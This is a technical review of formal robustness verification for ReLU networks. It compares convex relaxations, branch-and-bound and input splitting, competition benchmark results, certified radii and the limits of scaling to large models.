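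Relaxing small groups of units jointly gives a limited improvement on random layers. Take two units with random weights of ±1 and d inputs between −1 and 1. The triangles let both outputs reach d/2 at the centre of the box. Averages of real outputs could match this only if both pre-activations, a₁ and a₂, reached size d at the same points. But the two units' weights agree on only about half of the inputs, so |a₁| + |a₂| is never much more than d. A joint relaxation of the pair therefore roughly halves the sum of the two outputs that the triangles allow at the centre. For groups of five, the sum falls to about 0.4 of the triangles' value.

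For the layer of 10,000 units, groups of five would lower the maximum from 504,000 to roughly 200,000, which is still more than three times the true value. If output weights have both signs, each group can have one unit at its highest allowed output while the others stay low, so the error keeps growing with the number of groups. Any fixed group size improves the bound by a constant factor, but the growth with √m remains.

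### Semidefinite relaxation

The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues links all the units at once. It starts from the fact that z = max(0, a) holds exactly when z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z² = az. Only the products in these conditions are difficult to handle. To deal with them, the relaxation replaces the number 1 with a vector e of length 1, and every input and activation with a vector of its own. Each number becomes the dot product of its vector with e, and each product of two numbers becomes the dot product of their vectors. The vectors describe the real network if they are all multiples of e, but the relaxation also lets them point in other directions.

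For one unit, the equation z² = az puts the tip of z's vector on a sphere whose diameter is a's vector. The sphere's highest point is halfway between the height of a's vector and its length. All the pre-activation vectors are sums of the same input vectors, which cannot line up with every unit's weights at once. On random layers with summed outputs, this constraint is enough to stop the growth in looseness that occurs with the triangle relaxation.

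This relaxation fails on the identical pair. Suppose the vector of x has length ε and is perpendicular to e, so that x is 0. The sphere then extends from below 0 up to ε/2. One output can take the highest point while the other is the zero vector, so their difference can again be ±ε/2. With many copies of the pair, the errors can add up, and the total grows with width at the same rate as for the triangle.

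Two more constraints fix this. Both z₁ − x and z₂ are nonnegative, so their product is too, which gives z₁z₂ ≥ xz₂ = z₂². By the same argument, z₁z₂ ≥ z₁². Adding the two gives (z₁ − z₂)² ≤ 0. In vector form, this forces the two vectors to be equal. The method requires one such constraint for every ordered pair of units, or about 250,000 for a layer of 500.

The next table gives the maximum that each method computes for three small networks. The third network outputs the sum of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −ε and ε. The joint column assumes k-ReLU with k = 2 and exact knowledge of how the pre-activations vary together. The semidefinite column leaves out the extra products.

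| Network | True | Triangle | All inputs of a unit | Two units jointly | Semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair, difference | 0 | ε/2 | ε/2 | 0 | ε/2 |
| Larger of two numbers | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.21 |
| Sum of two different units | 2ε | 3ε | 2ε | 2ε | 2.41ε |

None of the three is exact on every row, and they fail on different ones, so combining them makes sense.

The semidefinite relaxation can even be looser than the triangle, and Salman and colleagues mention single-unit layers as one such case. At a pre-activation of zero, the triangle's height is −ℓu/(u − ℓ), while the sphere's is √(−ℓu)/2, which is greater unless ℓ = −u, when the two are equal. For the unit with c = 1 and absolute weights summing to 10, the heights at ε = 0.15 are 0.42 for the triangle and 0.56 for the sphere. At ε = 0.5 they are 2.40 and 2.45. The semidefinite relaxation is therefore worst relative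 to the triangle at small radii, where units have only just become unstable. A verifier can avoid this extra looseness by adding the triangle's upper line as a constraint.

Network size limits this method more than perturbation radius does. The vectors' dot products form a matrix with a row and column for every input and every unit. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, that matrix has about 826,000 distinct entries, and the count grows with the square of the total number of units.

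No efficient relaxation can be exact on every network with one hidden layer unless P = NP, because such networks can encode the Gale–Berlekamp switching game, as described earlier. With several hidden layers, errors such as the ±ε/2 that the semidefinite relaxation leaves in the identical pair also feed into the next layer, as they do for the triangle relaxation.

### Measured gains

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested two verifiers based on their relaxation. OptC2V adds the new limits to the linear programs in three rounds. FastC2V, a variant of DeepPoly, finds the point where DeepPoly's bound is worst, replaces the upper line of each unit with a new limit that this point violates, and repeats the backward pass once. In a worked example with four ReLUs, the true maximum is 3. Interval bounds give 4.5, DeepPoly gives 4 and FastC2V gives 3.83.

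They ran both on the first 1,000 test images for each of seven networks, leaving out any that the network misclassified. The table also includes published figures for kPoly, Singh and colleagues' verifier built on joint relaxation, taken from the kPoly paper. The column after the radius gives the number of images on which a gradient attack failed.

| Network | ε | Unbroken | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle programs | OptC2V | kPoly |
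|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 842 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 820 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 369 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 901 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 574 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 911 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 746 | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 831 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 |
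| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 482 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 |

(The last layer of each fully connected network has only ten units.)

On the five networks with ordinary training, OptC2V certified 1.7 to 2.1 times as many images as the triangle relaxation's linear programs. OptC2V, which considers all the inputs of one unit, and kPoly, which considers several units together, recovered about the same amount. Since neither method uses the other's addition, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest that combining them could do better than either alone.

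The gains were small on the last two networks, which were trained for robustness. On the large convolutional one, which was trained with a certified method, the triangle relaxation already certified 89% of the images that the attack could not break, so tighter relaxations had little left to recover.

FastC2V certified more images than the exact triangle programs on six of the seven networks, in 5 to 57 seconds per image. One well-chosen limit per unit was therefore often more effective than the whole triangle. Running FastC2V for more rounds did not help, because a limit that is tighter at one point is looser at others. OptC2V took between 1.2 and 4.1 times as long as the triangle programs. The paper's text gives the upper end as 2.7, but the timings for the large convolutional network imply 4.1. On the widest fully connected network, which has nine layers, OptC2V took nearly an hour per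 image.

We cannot tell from these results whether the gains hold as width grows, because the wider networks were tested at a smaller radius. In the six-layer network, OptC2V certified 51% of the unbroken images with 100 units per layer and 67% with 200, but the radius also fell from 0.026 to 0.015. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also varied the radius, on 16 networks for each of three architectures, and report that both of their verifiers performed well throughout. Even so, in the main comparison, a third to a half of the unbroken images remained uncertified for the ordinarily trained networks.

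### What exactness theorems promise

Some theoretical work examines which functions a relaxation can handle exactly if we can choose the network that computes them. Mao and colleagues summarise the result for single-unit relaxations from *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. Every continuous piecewise linear function of one input has some network that computes it with exact triangle bounds, but no ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs has exact triangle bounds.

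This impossibility theorem makes sense only as a statement about networks whose bounds must be exact on every box within some region, because an extra unit can make the upper bound exact on a single fixed box. Let y be the output of the usual network for the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, and add a unit to compute 1 − ReLU(1 − y). Since y never exceeds 1, the function is unchanged on this box. The new unit's output is never negative, so even interval bounds now give a maximum of exactly 1. On the smaller box, where both inputs are between 0 and ½, the new unit is stable and doesn't tighten the bound, so the triangle relaxation gives a maximum of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

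Joint relaxation passes that stricter test for this function because the convex hull of the hidden layer gives exact bounds on any box. Mao and colleagues extend the construction to the maximum of any number of inputs by comparing the inputs one at a time, using only one jointly relaxed unit per layer.

They also prove that for any ReLU network and any one box there is an equivalent network on which whole-layer hulls are exact. Their construction adds a few units at the end that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum. This leaves the network's real outputs unchanged and keeps the relaxation from including values outside that range. But building these units requires the exact minimum and maximum, which the verifier is supposed to compute. Clipping with one unit for each limit, as above, also makes interval bounds exact, so for a fixed box the theorem does not distinguish strong relaxations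 from weak ones.

For a given network, the results are mostly negative. Whole-layer hulls are exact for one hidden layer, but they can fail with more, as in the example of the triangle with two whiskers. Relaxing several consecutive layers together would remove the error in that example, but Mao and colleagues make this fail too by separating the network's two halves with layers that only copy their input. With enough of these layers, no group relaxed together reaches from one half to the other, so the relaxation still includes the false point (1, 1). This works even if the verifier takes exact hulls over 90% of the network's depth at a time; only a hull over the whole depth is always exact.

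The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not predict the error on an ordinary classifier, because few trained networks contain long stretches of copying layers. The existence theorems do not predict it either, because ordinary training does not favor the version of a function that is easiest to bound. Certified training does favor networks that are easier to bound, and Mao and colleagues suggest basing it on joint relaxations. This might preserve cancellation between units that interval training removes, although each step would need far more computation.

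## What looseness costs when certifying safety

A verifier cannot distinguish the error of its relaxation from real weakness in the network, so both count against the margin. Suppose the correct class leads a rival by M at the centre of the box. Perturbations of size ε can really lower this lead by up to D(ε), and the relaxation adds an error of G(ε). The verifier certifies the box only if

M > D(ε) + G(ε).

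The certified radius is where the two terms together reach M. The true safe radius is where D(ε) reaches M by itself.

### A smaller certificate for the same function

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and N pairs of hidden units. Each pair computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, and the margin is 1 − 5y plus the sum of all the pairs. The input box is centred at x = 0.05 and y = 0 and extends ε in each direction. The worst-case margin is therefore 1 − 5ε, and the true safe radius is 0.2 for every N. But once ε exceeds 0.05, the triangle relaxation allows each pair to lower the margin by up to (ε² − 0.05²)/(2ε).

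| Pairs N | Error at ε = 0.1 | Certified radius | True safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.111 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.086 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.069 | 0.2 |

At ε = 0.1, the real margin is 0.5. With 10 pairs, the certificate succeeds with 0.125 to spare, and with 20 it fails by 0.25, although both networks compute the same function. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the error at every radius but shrinks the certified radius by only 20% to 23%, because each pair's gap shrinks with the radius. The certified radius never falls below 0.05, because every unit is stable up to that radius.

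### Certified radii on handwritten digits

Wong and Kolter used Newton's method to find the certified radius of each digit image, which took five or six steps per image. Training on their bound at ε = 0.1 raised the typical radius from about 0.007 to about 0.1, both because the network became more robust and because the bound became tighter.

Integer programming could give the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input, but Wong and Kolter considered it too hard to scale even to networks of this size and reported no exact distances. The closest comparison uses the smaller digit classifier of Salman and colleagues, which has two hidden layers of 100 units. Interpolating between the radii they tested gives a median certified radius of about 0.024 for the fast bound, 0.026 for the linear programs and 0.031 for the exact solver. The exact solver ran out of time on many images, so the true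 median may be higher, but the PGD results put it below about 0.048. The fast bound's median radius is therefore between half and three quarters of the true median.

### Splitting on the state of a unit

Complete verifiers can recover lost certificates with branch and bound. If the relaxed margin is negative, the verifier divides the problem into two parts and bounds each one. It keeps dividing the parts with negative bounds until all the bounds are positive, it finds a real counterexample, or it runs out of time.

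A verifier can divide the problem by picking an unstable unit and treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. In the earlier example, where the correct class scores 1.2 and the rival's score is the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gave a margin of −0.3. The rival's score is x₁ when the one unstable unit is on and x₂ when it is off. Neither can exceed 1, so the margin is at least 0.2 in both cases, and the verifier certifies the box after one split.

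Each split adds a constraint, such as a ≥ 0, that the fast backward pass must account for. β-CROWN does this by subtracting βa from the margin before bounding it, for some β ≥ 0. Wherever a ≥ 0, the subtraction can only lower the margin, so the result is still a valid lower bound for that case. The verifier then tunes β to raise the bound, as α-CROWN does with the slopes. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), this avoids solving a linear program for every case, and a graphics card can bound thousands of cases at once.

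Once every unit has a fixed state, the network is affine and a linear program gives the exact margin. With k unstable units, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of states to check, or about 10¹¹³ for the roughly 375 unstable units in Raghunathan and colleagues' digit classifier.

Verifiers rarely need that many cases, because most bounds become positive well before every unit has a fixed state. How early this happens depends on the size of the relaxation error relative to the real margin. Suppose each cancelling pair has its own input, ranging from −0.1 to 0.1, and so adds an error of 0.05. If the real margin is 0.5, the bound is positive only when at most nine pairs still contribute errors. Splitting one unit of a pair makes both its units stable once the verifier recomputes their bounds. With 20 pairs, the verifier has to split 11 of them, which makes 2,048 cases. With 40 pairs, the relaxation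 error is only twice as large, but the verifier has to split 31 pairs, which makes about two billion cases, roughly a million times as many.

### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also tighten the bounds in every layer by cutting the input box into smaller boxes. Within each smaller box, as with a smaller perturbation radius, fewer units are unstable and their gaps are smaller. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves that dividing the input region tightens both the linear-programming and the semidefinite relaxation.

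The number of parts a proof needs depends on the direction of the cuts. For the larger of two numbers, cutting the square along its diagonal, x₁ = x₂, is the same as splitting on the unit, and it removes the whole error with two parts. If the verifier instead halves the range of each input, it gets four smaller squares. Only the square where both inputs are between ½ and 1 still fails, because its computed maximum is 1.25 and the limit is 1.2. Dividing that square into four in the same way completes the proof, with seven parts in total.

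Anderson and colleagues show that some finite partition always removes the linear program's error, but that finding the cut into two parts that leaves the smallest error is NP-hard. They therefore minimise a formula for an upper bound on the error. The resulting cut is generally not parallel to the sides of the box.

Splitting the input box into smaller boxes works well only when there are few inputs. Consider a first-layer unit that gives equal weight to all d inputs. Halving the range of one input reduces the half-width of the unit's range by a fraction 1/(2d), which is 10% for five inputs and 0.06% for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Splitting every input's range in two halves the unit's range, but this takes 32 boxes with five inputs and about 10²³⁶ with 784.

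This is why Vorobyov and Ilyushin associate input splitting with low-dimensional control tasks such as ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Dividing each input's range into ten makes 100,000 boxes, whereas the units have up to 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. For images, splitting on units is usually more practical, because one split fixes a unit's state no matter how many pixels feed into it.

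### What splitting recovers in practice

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition tests verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools on 3,373 regular-track problems.

One of the tools, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample with PGD and then tries to prove the claim with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. On the six benchmarks below, at least one other tool solved every problem, so the number of true claims is known.

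| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | True claims | Proved without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 203,000 | 59 | 14 (24%) |
| ReluSplitter (modified networks) | 5 to 3,000 | 13,000 to 625,000 | 96 | 28 (29%) |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 161 (39%) |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 54 (39%) |
| Dist Shift (distorted digits) | 792 | 342,000 to 855,000 | 64 | 53 (83%) |
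| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 4,000 | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 120 (99%) |

The safeNLP networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units, so their pre-activation bounds are exact, yet SuperSimple missed three out of five true claims. It missed only one on the malware classifiers, which are up to several hundred times larger. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how many certificates looseness costs. (Not all the missing proofs are necessarily due to the relaxation. SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, while most of the other tools had one.)

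The ReluSplitter benchmark makes networks harder to verify, without changing what they compute, by turning stable units into unstable ones. One way is to replace a unit whose output always equals its input a with ReLU(a − t) − ReLU(t − a) + t, which equals a for any t. If t lies inside the range of a, both new units are unstable and the triangle relaxation is no longer exact. This kind of change can isolate the effect of unstable units better than training or pruning, which also change the function. However, the competition report combines the results for the original and modified networks, so it does not show how much harder the modified networks were to verify.

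Another tool, Agate, combines interval bounds with input splitting. It proved 85 of the 139 true claims about ACAS Xu but none about the distorted digits, the malware classifiers or the image classifiers it attempted. It also proved nothing on LinearizeNN, which has only four inputs, so having few inputs is not always enough for this method to succeed.

### Where the best verifiers fail

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, counting both proofs and counterexamples. Of the 209 unsolved problems, 205 were in seven image benchmarks. The table shows six of these benchmarks. In the seventh, an object-detection benchmark, the tool solved 66 of 72 problems.

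| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Convolutional networks with certified training | not given | 360 s | 38 of 60 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Seven layers of 250 units, three datasets | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
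| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |

The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks and removed images that simple CROWN bounds could verify, so the solved shares would probably be higher on a random sample of images. A problem also counts as solved when a tool finds a counterexample. All 36 solved traffic-sign problems were solved this way, and no tool proved any claim about those networks.

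By contrast, α,β-CROWN solved every problem in the five benchmarks on control and related tasks that have at most six inputs each. On image-generating networks with five inputs and up to 68 million parameters, it solved 20 of 21 problems. For ACAS Xu, the original verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, taking at most 116 seconds per problem.

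Even small transformers remain difficult to verify. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and the perturbation radius is 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but no other tool confirmed this. The benchmark contains few or no known counterexamples, so it is a weak test for false proofs, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

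The benchmark with certified training gives the most direct evidence on width. Its proposer trained standard and wider versions of a seven-layer convolutional network and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ε | Timeouts, standard | Timeouts, wide | Certified, standard | Certified, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% | 66.04% | 60.28% |
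| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% | 35.49% | 34.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% | 27.81% | 28.35% |

The wider network times out about twice as often at the two smaller radii but no more often at 8/255. As in earlier experiments, training at the larger radius seems to suppress the effect of width.

At 2/255, these timeouts make it impossible to say which network is more robust. Any image that timed out may be robust, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide one. Someone choosing between them by certified accuracy would pick the standard network, which may be less robust.

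### False alarms and the limits of a certificate

Looseness can stop a verifier from certifying a safe input, but any certificate it does issue is still correct. Wong and Kolter use this property to detect attacks on a deployed network. Suppose the verifier certifies that the network gives every input within ε of a new input x the same answer as x. If an attacker made x by changing an original image by at most ε, the original is within ε of x and gets that answer too. So if the network classified the original correctly, it also classifies x correctly, and the attack has failed.

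The detector raises an alarm whenever it cannot certify an input. It therefore never misses a successful attack within the radius, but it also raises false alarms. For Wong and Kolter's certified digit classifier at ε = 0.1, their error figures imply alarms on between 4.0% and 5.8% of unaltered test images. For the ordinarily trained network, the share is at least 98.9%, which makes the detector useless. (Many of these images really are close to a misclassified input, so tighter bounds would remove only some of the alarms.)

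A certificate covers only the perturbations in its box. It does not show that the network's original answer was right, and attacks can fall outside a small box. Wong and Kolter mention glasses designed to defeat face recognition, and simple rotations and translations that fool image classifiers. Moving a digit by one pixel can turn a pixel at its edge from black to white, so a box containing the shifted image would need a radius close to 1.

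The MetaRoom benchmark, which concerns cameras on indoor robots, shows how small a certified region can be. It tests camera movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 claims and found counterexamples to six. The counterexamples may not be real camera views, because the benchmark's input region is itself a loose approximation of the camera movement. It gives every pixel its own range and so includes images that no camera position produces.

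Floating-point rounding can still make a certificate false, because a tiny positive margin can become negative when the operations run in a different order. The competition's organisers now require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output satisfies the specification only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, they accept the answer but do not treat it as evidence against another tool's proof. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT on CPUs, also account for rounding in their bounds. Programming errors are a separate risk, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

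### Reaching larger models

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that formal verifiers run out of time or give very loose bounds on networks with more than roughly ten million parameters. The survey is about certifying that a network has no hidden backdoor, and this limit does not hold for every kind of claim. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. But some of these claims allow only a single pixel to change, which makes them much easier to prove than claims that let every pixel change by the same amount.

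Memory is another obstacle, and saving it can make the bounds looser. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided both the weights and the bound calculations between two graphics cards, which halved peak memory use but required interval bounds for some hidden layers. At ε = 0.02, this changed the output bounds by up to about 6 for a digit classifier labelled 256×4 and by up to about 790 for a deeper one labelled 256×6. Dividing only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN keeps for each unit it bounds took up most of the memory, rather than the weights.

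For large language models, the size of the input set is also a problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs may have to try all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The paper argues that practical verification needs input sets with structure that a verifier can exploit, such as sets defined by a formal grammar.

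*BEAVER* (2025) notes that researchers generally consider sound verification of language models infeasible at their current size. To limit the outputs it has to check, its method covers only responses whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. The experiments test for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest is about 50,000 times the size of the competition's vision transformers, but the guarantee doesn't cover less probable responses or a whole box of inputs.

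Randomised smoothing certifies predictions without relaxing the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p > ½, the answer cannot change for any perturbation of Euclidean length less than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Neither the network's width nor its number of unstable units appears in this formula.

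The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and it holds only with high probability because p is estimated from samples. It can also allow very little change per pixel when every pixel may change. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the Euclidean radius is about 1.16. For an image with 150,000 inputs, the largest box that fits inside this ball has a half-width of 0.003, which is less than one brightness step.
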